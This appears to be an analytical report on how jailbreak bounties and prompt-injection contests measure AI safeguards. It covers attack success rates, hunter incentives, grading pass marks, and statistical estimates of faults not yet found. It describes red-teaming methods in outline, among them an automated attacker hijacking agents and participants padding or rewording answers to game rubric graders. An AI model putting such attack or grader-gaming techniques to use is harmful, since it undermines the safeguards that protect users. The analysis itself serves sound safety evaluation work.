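When every model fails, failure alone doesn't distinguish them, but organisers can still rank them by how often and how quickly they fail. A large number of attempts makes the ranking fairly precise. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, or roughly 1,670 times. If attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8.1% to 8.9%. For Opus 4.5, with roughly 60 successful attacks in 12,000 attempts, it would be about 0.4% to 0.6%.

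The real uncertainty is larger, because one person can send hundreds of versions of the same attack. Participants also chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The gap between Gemini and Opus is too wide for these problems to explain easily, but a ranking of two models with similar rates would be much less reliable.

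The rates are harder to apply outside the contest because participants, unlike most real attackers, could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message. That is reasonable for the conditions they tested, but only if attackers are no more skilled than the participants.

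Rare finds call for different statistics. If successes occur independently and at a constant rate, Stormrae's five successes are compatible with a true average of 1.6 to 11.7 for the same number of prompts. This is a sevenfold range, from about 0.03 to 0.18 per thousand prompts. With a single find, as in Anthropic's last published campaign, the interval is 0.03 to 5.6 finds, a more than 200-fold range. Readers need the number of finds, the effort behind them and the resulting interval, but the first two are missing for OpenAI's biology bounties.

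Developers already know that their agents sometimes fall for prompt injections, so the thousandth success in an open contest is hardly evidence that their testers missed something, though the contest may still give them new attacks to train against. A rare break of a safeguard that has survived long internal testing is much more likely to reveal a fault that the testers missed.

Even when a contest collects many attempts, its results depend on who is searching. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and set it against GPT-5.1 in a replica of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios. Human red-teamers had succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. These are OpenAI's figures, and the comparison is somewhat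 unfair to the humans, who had less time to attack GPT-5.1 because the organisers added it partway through the contest. Even so, someone judging safety by the human result would have thought GPT-5.1 secure in 87% of the scenarios, when it was secure in at most 16%.

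## Who takes part, and which faults do the rewards lead them to look for?

Bounty hunters decide what to attack, how long to keep trying and whether to report what they find. Money is only one influence on these decisions, but organisers control it directly. A simple model shows how it affects a programme's count of faults.

### When is a search worth the time?

Someone who finds a jailbreak and reports it can expect to receive, on average:

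**expected payment = prize × chance of being first × chance of acceptance**

Another hour of searching is worthwhile for a hunter if the chance of success in that hour, multiplied by the expected payment, exceeds what the hour is worth to them. Once the hunter has found a jailbreak, reporting it makes financial sense only if the expected payment exceeds the value of other uses, such as publishing or selling it.

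Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hunter values an hour of work at $100 and expects a 50% chance of being the first to report a fault and an 80% chance of having the report accepted. The expected payment is then 40% of the prize.

| Prize | Expected payment for a find | Chance of success per hour needed to break even | Chance of success within 100 hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
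| $50,000 | $20,000 | 0.5% | 39% |

Looking for a fault is worth a hunter's time only if the chance of finding it in an hour, multiplied by the prize, is at least what the hunter could earn in that hour elsewhere. Doubling the prize halves the chance needed, so harder faults become worth looking for.

In practice, the chances seem to be much lower. Anthropic's last published campaign recorded one high-risk fault in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 0.06% per hour. At that rate, even a guaranteed $35,000 would be worth about $20 an hour. The 2024 bounty paid about the same. Sharma and colleagues report that almost $3,000 of the $95,000 went to survey payments, which leaves about $92,000 in bounties for an estimated 4,720 hours of work. The public demo in February 2025 paid about $15 an hour.

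These averages include everyone who won nothing. Participants who kept going presumably expected to do better than average, put a low value on their time, or were motivated partly by reputation or fun.

Bounty hunters also risk having their reports rejected. In 2015, nearly 600 people sent about 1,500 reports to HackerOne's bounty on its own software. The company resolved 58 valid flaws and paid for 38 of them. It paid $41,100 in total to 41 people, about 7% of participants. Vetted jailbreak hunters may face better odds. Reviewers of the 2024 bounty marked only about 15% of reports as not applicable, although many of the rest were partial breaks.

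Nobody knows the hourly chance of success in advance, so hunters must estimate it as they go. Someone who began by assuming 1% and has failed for 200 hours should suspect that the estimate was too high, because at 1% they would have had an 87% chance of succeeding by then. Most people will give up well before that, which leaves the hardest faults to hunters who are unusually confident or don't much care about the money.

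### What happened when software bounties paid more

We can check parts of this model against research on ordinary software bounties. The best evidence on reward size comes from Google, which raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Rewards rose most for flaws in the most sensitive systems and stayed the same for flaws in the least sensitive ones. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared reports from before and after the change. Their data covered 957 flaws that 487 people found in 2023 and 2024.

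The monthly number of flaws rose by about 13, or 37%, but the evidence that the new rewards caused this was weak. The change was clearer among the most valuable reports. Reports that reviewers singled out for exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose by 157%. The monthly number of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three. Wang and colleagues found no significant increase in any type of flaw in two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

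Economists describe such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Wang and colleagues estimate it at 1.34 for the exceptional reports, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 5.39, and at 0.24 for flaws of high or critical severity. Google's average payment for severe flaws more than tripled, but the number of such flaws rose by just 55%. Higher payments evidently increase reports of some kinds of fault more than others. Wang and colleagues warn that something else may have changed at the same time, and the counts of exceptional reports are small.

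After the rewards rose, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a few of them were unusually productive, and existing hunters found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. Incidental hunters report what they happen to notice while using a product, and a larger prize hardly affects them. If jailbreak hunters are similar, a larger prize mainly changes what a small group of experts does.

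This makes changes in the number of reports over time harder to interpret. If OpenAI received more reports after doubling its biology prize, its safeguards might have become weaker, or the larger prize might have made the work worthwhile for professionals.

An older comparison suggests that the form of the reward matters too. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Firefox paid a fixed amount for each flaw, while Chrome usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward. Chrome paid about $580,000 across 501 bounties, and Firefox paid about $570,000 across 190.

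Two programmes are too few to establish that hunters prefer lottery-like rewards, and the browsers also differed in design and popularity. The study does show that a modest bounty programme can find many flaws, since outsiders found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimate that each programme cost about as much as one developer on a browser security team. Most rewarded hunters received only one reward, and the work typically paid less than a full-time job.

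### Why hunters move on

Hunters can also choose between programmes. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) analysed public data from HackerOne and from Wooyun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws in websites. On HackerOne, organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports, but many organisations received fewer over time. Companies that pay well are often also well known, so pay may not explain all of the difference.

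Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how hunters move between 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They modelled the expected payoff as the chance of reaching a given number of finds, multiplied by the total reward for that many. Within a single programme, the chance fell faster than the reward rose, so on their fitted curves the expected payoff at a hunter's tenth find was about 35% of the payoff at the first. Across all programmes combined, it was about 55% higher at the tenth find than at the first.

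It therefore makes sense for hunters to take the easy finds and then move to another programme. The data fit this, since in the researchers' simplest regression each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. They expected the oldest programmes to lose the most reports, but these lost fewer than younger ones. The researchers also had no record of hours worked, so they couldn't tell whether hunters had run out of ideas or had seen a better offer.

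Maillart and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in skill and mindset. Each person looks at a system in a particular way, finds the flaws that approach can reveal, and then struggles to find more. Recruiting someone new may therefore uncover more flaws than persuading a veteran to stay. In their data, a programme with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many finds, though programmes with plenty of flaws probably attract more hunters.

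Hunters also prefer products that people already use. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, counted 1,297 outsiders who had reported flaws in stable releases of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, but only 198 who had reported flaws in its development releases. For Firefox, the numbers were 413 and 285. A developer that wants outsiders to find faults before release may need to direct them to early versions, as Anthropic does with its targeted rounds on unreleased classifiers.

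### Prizes for speed, novelty and brevity

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got all ten questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team that got them all answered using several prompts. Most software bounties pay the first person to report each flaw, so other hunters can still earn money by finding different ones. In OpenAI's program, the main prize would go to the first universal jailbreak, whatever flaw it used. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial wins, but it promised nothing for a second universal jailbreak.

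If only the first hunter to find a qualifying fault wins the prize, we can infer very little from a single win about whether the safeguard had one such fault or twenty. The rule also favours hunters who can quickly adapt a technique they already have, since someone with an original idea that takes longer to develop risks finishing after the prize has gone. The faults found are therefore likely to be close to known ones.

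Anthropic's standing programme pays for each novel universal jailbreak, and pays more when the resulting answers are more detailed and accurate. Hunters can keep searching after their first success, which makes the count of jailbreaks more informative. But a hunter who has broken the system once will probably use what they learned to look for similar faults, so several finds may come from one weak area. Hunters also have an incentive to present two related techniques as separate discoveries, so the count depends partly on what Anthropic judges to be novel.

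Neither programme gives hunters much reason to pursue a technique that unlocks only one very dangerous answer. Both reward reaching a set standard, so hunters may stop once they reach it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the 2024 bounty could be paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, and that a better incentive might have led them to find more powerful attacks.

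Contest organisers can reward short attacks as well as successful ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the seven highest scorers won between $250 and $8,000. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also earned a $200 prize, which other participants could take by finding a shorter one.

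The points system mostly rewards breaking more challenges. Cutting an attack from 300 tokens to 250 gains 50 points, while breaking another challenge gains several thousand, so anyone trying to climb the leaderboard has good reason to try a working technique on every challenge where it might succeed. Attack length mainly affects the ranking of people who have broken the same number of challenges.

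The $200 prizes reward brevity directly. Nasr and colleagues wanted to encourage innovation, and having to shorten an attack may well lead people to new ideas, but it may also produce many polished versions of an old one. Both rules put attacks that need a long build-up at a disadvantage, although a real attacker would hardly mind a few hundred extra tokens. The results are therefore good evidence that short attacks exist, but weaker evidence of how common long ones are.

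### Biology prizes and security prizes

OpenAI's biology prize competes with its rewards for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company raised those rewards in November 2026. It now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. For an exceptional critical flaw, the base can reach $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

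The $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak is less than a third of that maximum, but more than the base reward for most critical flaws. Security researchers, though, can report many flaws, earn more for well-written reports and qualify for larger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty programme. OpenAI offers biology researchers one large reward and may give smaller ones for partial wins, so someone who needs a steady income would probably choose security work.

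It is unclear how many people could switch between hunting software bugs and jailbreaking models, because finding a flaw in a company's servers takes different skills from persuading a model to discuss pathogens. Even among Google's software bounties, Wang and colleagues found very little overlap between participants in programmes that raised their rewards and participants in those that didn't. The gap in pay may therefore have little effect on the number of experienced jailbreak hunters today, but it may still influence which skill newcomers learn.

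Raising prizes indefinitely could also weaken internal testing and cause it to miss more faults. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* warns that six-figure rewards could tempt developers and testers to leave salaried jobs and live off bounties. That seems unlikely while only exceptional finds earn such sums, and Finifter and colleagues' results suggest that most hunters make far less than a salary.

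### Who gets in

These incentives affect only the hunters a program admits. For its 2024 bounty, Anthropic had its model Claude 3 Opus score applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and invited those who scored highest. Most of them had tried jailbreaking before, and some were full-time bounty hunters, but the group also included professors and newcomers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty included both new applicants and people from a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers. OpenAI's 2026 programme asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, so someone with an unusual approach but no affiliation might look like a weak candidate.

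Vetting makes sense for a programme that invites people to seek dangerous biological information, but it narrows the search. Maillart and colleagues note that private programmes reduce the pool of researchers, and a smaller pool may find fewer faults and fewer kinds of fault. *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015) reports research from Penn State University showing that hunters found a wider variety of flaws as their community grew.

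Nasr and colleagues' contest shows how much results can depend on who takes part. They compared participants with an automated attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, but only three people attempted all 29. The best of the three succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the automated attack, and the other two did worse than the automated attack. An organiser who had invited only one of those two would have thought the defences much stronger than they were.

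The ethics score is a more basic problem for measurement because it is meant to exclude the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. A dishonest applicant may still get through by writing a thoughtful answer about ethics. Sharma and colleagues accept that their participants represent only a subset of possible adversaries.

Bounty participants have advantages over a typical misuser. They may receive free access, feedback on their answers and a description of the system, and nobody bans them for trying. Most are probably better at jailbreaking than the non-expert in the usual threat scenario. If a technique took participants hundreds of hours to find, a novice is unlikely to discover it alone.

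Unlike bounty participants, misusers don't need to be first, satisfy a grader or use one technique for every question. They can copy a jailbreak, combine several and settle for partial answers to the questions that matter to them. A well-funded group could also keep searching long after a $50,000 prize had stopped being worth the effort. Bounty results are therefore more reassuring about novices working alone than about organised groups.

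Software data suggest that these differences affect what people find. Atefi and colleagues compared flaws in Chromium and Firefox that outside hunters reported, flaws that internal teams found and flaws that real attackers exploited. The types of flaw differed significantly between all three groups. Bounties are therefore a useful supplement to internal testing, because hunters find flaws that employees don't, but a bounty's count is less useful for predicting what attackers will find.

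### Publish, wait or sell

Some people who could break a safeguard never report to its developer, perhaps because they want credit for the discovery, distrust the company or have a better offer. Maillart and colleagues note that finding a rare flaw can help make a career, and that some researchers are tempted to sell flaws on the black market. They recommend making reporting quick and predictable, because delays and uncertainty make the alternatives more attractive. Jailbreak sellers have no obvious reason to publish their sales, so a low count of reported flaws could mean that people sold the best ones elsewhere.

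A hunter can also delay reporting a fault in the hope of a larger reward. OpenAI's July 2026 increase applied to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, so anyone who had held back a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 since June could have hoped for twice the money. They risked someone else reporting it first or OpenAI fixing the fault. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, it reduced the incentive to wait by promising to top up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

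Maillart and colleagues describe a proposed auction that deliberately uses this tension. The reward starts low and rises until someone reports a flaw, and only the first person to report it gets paid. If hunters compete, the reward paid would roughly indicate how hard the flaw was to find. But it would also depend on how many people were looking and what else they could earn.

### The case for and against secrecy

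The non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's standing programme covers more than jailbreaks. Participants need the company's permission to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or who else is taking part, though they may disclose their own participation. OpenAI's terms are similarly broad.

Some of this confidentiality is justified. A published jailbreak may work on other companies' models, and a developer may be unable to fix it quickly. The test questions concern biological threats and would be less useful in later rounds if published. Confidentiality also lets a company tell hunters more about how its safeguards work, which makes the test harder for those safeguards to pass.

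A strict agreement that forbids publication may keep away hunters who value publishing. Suppose publishing a jailbreak would be worth $12,000 in reputation and future work to the invented hunter from earlier. Under a strict agreement, the $25,000 prize offers an expected $10,000, so they would do better to publish and never join. If the company let them publish after a fix, they could have both, worth $22,000 in total. Doubling the prize to $50,000 under a strict agreement would offer an expected $20,000. Permission to publish later therefore attracts this hunter slightly more than doubling the prize does, and the company pays no extra prize money. This assumes that the hunter doesn't mind the delay and that the fault can be fixed.

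Security researchers commonly delay publishing software flaws to give the company time to repair them, a practice called responsible disclosure. This works less well for jailbreaks because a fix may block one version of a technique and leave others working. That is a reason to delay publication longer or leave out the details. It's a much weaker reason to keep secret how many jailbreaks people found and how long they searched, because those numbers would help outsiders judge the safeguard without teaching anyone how to break it.

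Joining a programme also gives a hunter some protection. As Atefi and colleagues explain, a software bounty gives hackers permission to test a product. In an invitation-only programme, only those admitted have that permission. People whom the company rejects, or who refuse to sign the agreement, may reasonably worry that reporting a jailbreak means admitting that they broke the rules. If people outside the programme could report safely, they would not have that worry, and the developer would hear about faults that its chosen participants never looked for.

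## How do payout thresholds and grading change the number of faults counted?

Organisers usually use a pass mark to decide whether a submitted report describes a jailbreak. Moving the mark can change the recorded number of faults several-fold, even if the safeguard and the attacks stay the same.

### Scoring an answer against an unprotected model

Anthropic's published bounty results all use a grading method that Sharma and colleagues describe in detail. They put each target question to a "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse, and collected five answers. A language model listed the key facts in each answer, grouped them by topic, and merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping mainly the topics that most of the answers shared. A submitted answer earns one point for each topic it covers, however many facts it gives on that topic.

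Anthropic set the 2024 pass mark at half the unprotected model's average score, rounded up to a whole point. One published rubric has 12 topics, and the unprotected model covered 9.2 of them on average. Half of that is 4.6, so an answer could pass with five points while leaving out seven of the 12 topics.

For their automated tests, the same researchers required only a quarter of the unprotected score, which is three points on this rubric, but a language model also had to confirm that the text answered the original question. They had found that separating this judgement from the scoring reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. The bounty required more points but did not include this final check.

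The pass mark also depends on the model. A more capable model gives fuller answers without safeguards, so half of its detail may help an attacker more than half of an older model's. Two campaigns with the same rules could therefore find the same number of faults but of quite different severity.

### Recounting the same attacks

Sharma and colleagues published the distribution of their results as well as the headline result, so readers can apply other pass marks to the 2024 bounty. Cunningham and colleagues give enough detail to do the same for most of the later campaigns.

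| System | Most questions answered at half detail | All questions answered at half detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype (ten questions) | 9 (more than six) | 0 |
| Last generation (eight questions) | 13 (more than five) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier (eight questions) | 2 (more than five) | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade (eight questions) | 5 (more than five) | Unclear |
| Production-grade (eight questions) | 1 (more than five) | 0 |

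For the same 85 reports, the 2024 bounty's count rises from zero to nine if answering seven of the ten questions is enough. If the answers must be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report answers more than five questions.

The cascade's entry is unclear because Cunningham and colleagues rule out only attacks that got answers with "similar" detail to an unprotected model's on every question. "Similar" sounds stricter than half the detail, but their abstract uses "comparable in detail" for the production-grade system, and the results section shows that this meant half. They may have used "similar" just as loosely, in which case the cascade's count is also zero.

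The counting rule can also change the apparent progress from one system to the next. Between the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, the discovery rate fell by 53% for attacks that answered more than five questions, but by only 23%, from 0.0058 to 0.0044 per thousand queries, for attacks that answered all eight.

Even that smaller fall is almost no evidence that the newer system, the exchange classifier, was harder to break. Participants found five universal attacks in about 921,000 queries across the two campaigns. If both systems had been equally easy to break, we would expect 3.8 of the five to be against the older system and 1.2 against the newer one, and the actual split was four and one. The looser rule gives more data, with a split of 13 and two, but a split at least that favourable to the newer system would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

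Both rules have good arguments for them. The stricter one, which counts only perfect scores, suits the threat of a novice working through a long process. But it discards most of the evidence, and six answers out of eight may be enough for someone who can get the other two from a textbook or a second jailbreak.

### What hunters have no reason to show

Participants in the 2024 bounty earned more for answering more questions, but nothing extra for giving more than half of the unprotected model's detail on any one question. They learned only whether each answer had passed, not its score. Someone whose technique could have extracted 90% of the detail might have stopped at answers that scored 55%.

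A hunter's recorded score is only a lower bound on what the technique could have achieved, a limitation statisticians call censoring.

This weakens the recount that found no report matching the unprotected model's detail on more than five questions. Participants had no financial incentive to submit more detailed answers, so the ones they sent may not be the most detailed they could get. The finding that no report passed all ten questions at half detail is stronger evidence, because participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report that did.

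Anthropic changed the rewards before its campaigns on the cascade and the production-grade system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a multiplier of 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. On a $20,000 reward, one more such answer would add about $1,000. A hunter who values an hour at $100 would spend at most ten hours on it, and fewer if success was uncertain. The multiplier probably made some reports more detailed, but it only moved the censoring point from 50% to 75%, because an answer with 76% of the detail still earns as much as one with 100%.

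### New rules between campaigns

The multiplier was one of several changes Anthropic made at the same time. Each was a sensible way to get more useful reports, but together they make the last two campaigns hard to compare with the first two.

| Change | Likely effect on high-risk faults per thousand queries |
|---|---|
| Larger rewards for universal attacks | Higher, because hunters put more work into broad techniques |
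| Smaller rewards for attacks that answer fewer questions | Lower, if hunters stop reporting partial successes |
| Four of the eight questions replaced | Either way, depending on how hard the new ones are |
| Earlier questions and their rubrics given to participants | Higher, because hunters can see what graders look for |
| Free model access instead of a limited amount of credit | Lower, because hunters can afford more attempts per idea |

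One unusually hard question, like the hardest in the 2024 bounty, can keep the count of universal jailbreaks near zero. Replacing it with an easier one could raise the count a lot, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

The safest comparisons are therefore between campaigns that used the same rules. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier were tested under one set of rules, and the cascade and the production-grade system under the other. In both pairs, the newer system had the lower rate. The comparison between the exchange classifier and the cascade, whose rates were nearly identical, is the least reliable in the series because the rules changed between them.

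Outsiders can't attempt such comparisons for Anthropic's standing programme. The company grades reports with an internal rubric and decides for itself what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information. It could raise or lower the pass mark without anyone outside the programme noticing.

### High scores without useful answers

Grading by rubric can also inflate the number of faults counted by including some that hardly exist. Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports from 2024 and concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading. Some had reworded dangerous questions into harmless ones on related subjects. Others had got the model to write at great length, which made some of the text more likely to match the rubric.

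Sharma and colleagues published two example answers to a question about extracting a toxin, with the sensitive details removed. Both answers describe ordinary laboratory chemistry and never mention the toxin. One scored five out of 12 and barely passed. The other scored eight, compared with ten for a sample answer from the unprotected model. They judged both less useful for causing harm than the unprotected model's answer.

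The second example suggests that a higher pass mark would not solve this. On that rubric, 75% of the unprotected average is 6.9 points, so an answer with eight points would earn the bonus that Anthropic later introduced. The bonus rewards answers that cover more topics, and an innocent answer can cover many.

The grader's instructions help explain why length worked. Under them, the language model was to give credit for relevant terms even if the answer seemed to be hiding them in irrelevant text. This rule is sensible when an attacker has disguised a harmful answer, but it also gives points to a long harmless answer that happens to use the right vocabulary. A stricter rule would reject more padded answers but also miss more disguised ones.

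Sharma and colleagues write that "many" high-scoring outputs were much less helpful than their scores implied. They give no number, so it is unclear how many of the nine broad successes this affects. Anthropic benefits from this claim because it makes the safeguard look stronger, but the published examples support it. The number of attacks that would have helped a criminal with most of the questions could be anywhere from zero to nine.

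Because of censoring, a recorded score is a lower bound on the score the technique could have reached. But gaming may make that score overstate how useful the answer is.

### Real faults that don't count

Wrongly rejected reports are harder to spot than wrongly accepted ones, because rejected reports rarely appear in published results. The rubric could cause some of these errors. It keeps the topics that most of the unprotected model's answers share, so a correct answer that uses an unusual approach could score badly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grading may produce both false negatives and false positives, but don't estimate how many.

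Scope rules exclude other faults by design. In 2024, the researchers dropped nine reports because they targeted the wrong subject. Some of these may have been real jailbreaks, where the model produced something it should have refused. They were irrelevant to a test of classifiers for weapons questions, but they would matter for estimating how many faults the whole system has.

Anthropic's standing programme covers only jailbreaks of its classifiers, and the company asks people to report technical flaws such as misconfigurations through a separate channel. If a hunter found another deployment error like the 128-token leak of 2024, it might appear in the security team's records but not in the jailbreak count.

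OpenAI may also move a submission between its Safety Bug Bounty and its security bounty, depending on which team is responsible. In an earlier version of its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, the company excluded jailbreaks, saying that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a form instead, without a reward. These reports were not included in the bounty's count, although OpenAI could still use them to improve its models.

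Even a clear numerical rule, such as OpenAI's requirement that an agent hijack work at least half the time, can reject faults by chance. The company doesn't state how many attempts it makes. If reviewers tried each attack ten times, an attack that works 60% of the time in the long run would fail the test about 17% of the time, and one that works 45% of the time would pass about half the time. More attempts would reduce these errors but take more of the reviewers' time.

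### OpenAI's all-or-nothing rule

OpenAI's biology bounties set a different kind of pass mark. Under the rules for GPT-5, the single prompt had to work in a new chat with no earlier messages and avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI hasn't published how it judges whether an answer succeeds, so nobody can convert this standard into Anthropic's "half detail".

The 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 kept these conditions but asked five questions instead of ten, so a win would not have meant quite the same thing as a win in 2025. If a prompt has a 90% chance of getting each question answered, and the questions are independent, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten answered and a 59% chance of getting all five answered. The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that works on one biology question is likely to work on others. The five questions may also have been harder.

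OpenAI's requirement of one prompt and a clean chat seems to rule out techniques that build up gradually over a conversation, which some participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty reported using. Anthropic's graders were more flexible. One of the two published examples combined the model's responses to four separate prompts into an answer to one question. In Anthropic's public demo, two of the four winning teams used several jailbreaks and would not have met OpenAI's main criterion.

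The GPT-5.5 rules no longer list the $10,000 prize that both 2025 bounties offered for getting every answer with several prompts. A hunter with three prompts that together answered every question could now get at most a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, as could someone with one prompt that answered four of the five. Some of these hunters will keep working and others may decide that the report isn't worth writing, so OpenAI is less likely to learn of a partial break that an attacker could use immediately.

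The moderation condition is easier to defend. An attacker who sets off an alarm may lose their account before they get many answers, so it makes sense to test the monitoring along with the model. But the rule puts a prompt that the model refuses in the same category as one that gets every answer while setting off an alarm. The second is far more worrying if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

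### Machine-written reports

Graders also need time to read reports. This was manageable in the 2024 bounty because HackerOne's reviewers had only 113 reports and used Claude to score them. Ordinary software bounties have since shown what can happen when reports take almost no effort to write.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, blamed an "explosion in AI slop reports", many of which took a long time to disprove, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The project once received seven AI-generated submissions in 16 hours. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for similar reasons. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most of the reports were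 false or of low quality.

Google has more reviewers than most, but on 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty until at least the first quarter of 2027. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid. Google may still accept some of these reports through its cloud bounty, so part of one programme's count could move to another. The open-source programme's finds would drop sharply in October without any improvement in the software.

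Too many bad reports can lower the count even while the programme stays open. In a hypothetical programme, reviewers can check 50 reports a month and receive 50, of which 20 are genuine. If submissions rise to 200 and all the extra ones are worthless, reviewers who check 50 at random will find only about five of the 20 genuine faults. Hunters who wait months for a reply may also stop sending genuine reports.

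A quick filter would help a great deal. If it removed 95% of the worthless reports and mistakenly removed 10% of the genuine ones, reviewers would have 27 left to check, 18 of them genuine. Such a filter is hard to build. According to LWN, Stenberg tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough to keep the bounty open.

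Node.js, a project that maintains software for running JavaScript, now requires reporters to have a minimum HackerOne Signal score, which reflects the quality of their past reports. This should remove many poor reports, but it may also turn away newcomers whose first report is good. The project has also paused its payouts because it lost funding (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

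Some of the extra reports are valid. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's explanation that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than projects could repair them. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) describes recipients as overwhelmed by both sorting reports and fixing flaws. A programme's closure is much stronger evidence that many faults remain when it results from too many valid reports than when it results from invalid ones.

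Whether a finding counts as valid also depends on the pass mark, as it does for jailbreaks. Stenberg reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that curl's maintainers checked a batch of 45 AI-generated findings and confirmed five (11%) as security vulnerabilities, which was below the average for the reports they had received that year. But another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 91% of the findings identified a real fault in the program.

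Jailbreak bounties have better defences against this problem than software bounties, because the developers vet participants and the model's own answers are the evidence. In 2024, participants had to supply the identifiers of their exchanges with Claude. If a report passed on at least two questions, the organisers retrieved the original exchanges and graded them again, so they would have caught an invented success. None of the bounties that closed over machine-written reports was a jailbreak bounty. Even with automated grading, a reviewer who has confirmed that a jailbreak works still has to decide whether someone else has already reported it.

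## What can duplicate reports say about faults not yet found?

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a fault. Anthropic requires a jailbreak to be "novel", though its public page doesn't define the term. Paying once makes sense for a company that wants to repair faults, because a second report usually adds little to the first. Paying for both would also tempt people to share a jailbreak and submit it separately.

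If hunters working independently keep reporting the same few faults, they have probably found most of the faults they can easily find. If every report describes a new fault, many more probably remain to be found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have failed to catch, with methods that need only simple arithmetic.

### Three ways to estimate what is missing

A hypothetical bounty receives 19 valid reports of 12 distinct faults. Hunters report seven of the faults once, three of them twice and two of them three times.

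The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next report will describe a new fault:

**chance that the next report is new ≈ f1 / n**

Here f1 is the number of faults with exactly one report, and n is the total number of reports. To see why this works, we can pick one of the 19 reports at random and treat it as if it hadn't arrived yet. It would reveal a new fault only if no other report describes the same fault. That is true of seven of the 19 reports, so the chance is 7/19, or about 37%.

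Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of faults, including those that nobody has reported:

**total faults ≈ S + f1² / (2 × f2)**

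S is the number of distinct faults found so far, and f2 is the number with exactly two reports. Suppose every fault is equally easy to find, hunters report each one λ times on average, and reports arrive at random. Then the number of faults with one report should be λ times the number with none, and the number with two reports should be λ/2 times the number with one. In the example, f2/f1 is 3/7, so λ is 6/7, or about 0.86. Dividing the seven faults with one report by 0.86 gives about eight faults with none, which brings the total to about 20. The formula does the same calculation in one step.

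The Lincoln-Petersen method compares two groups that search separately:

**total faults ≈ n1 × n2 / m**

Suppose the bounty finds 12 faults and a separate team of experts finds eight, four of which the bounty also found. The experts have found a third of the bounty's faults. If they have also found a third of all the faults, there are 24 in total. The two groups have found 16 between them, so eight remain undiscovered.

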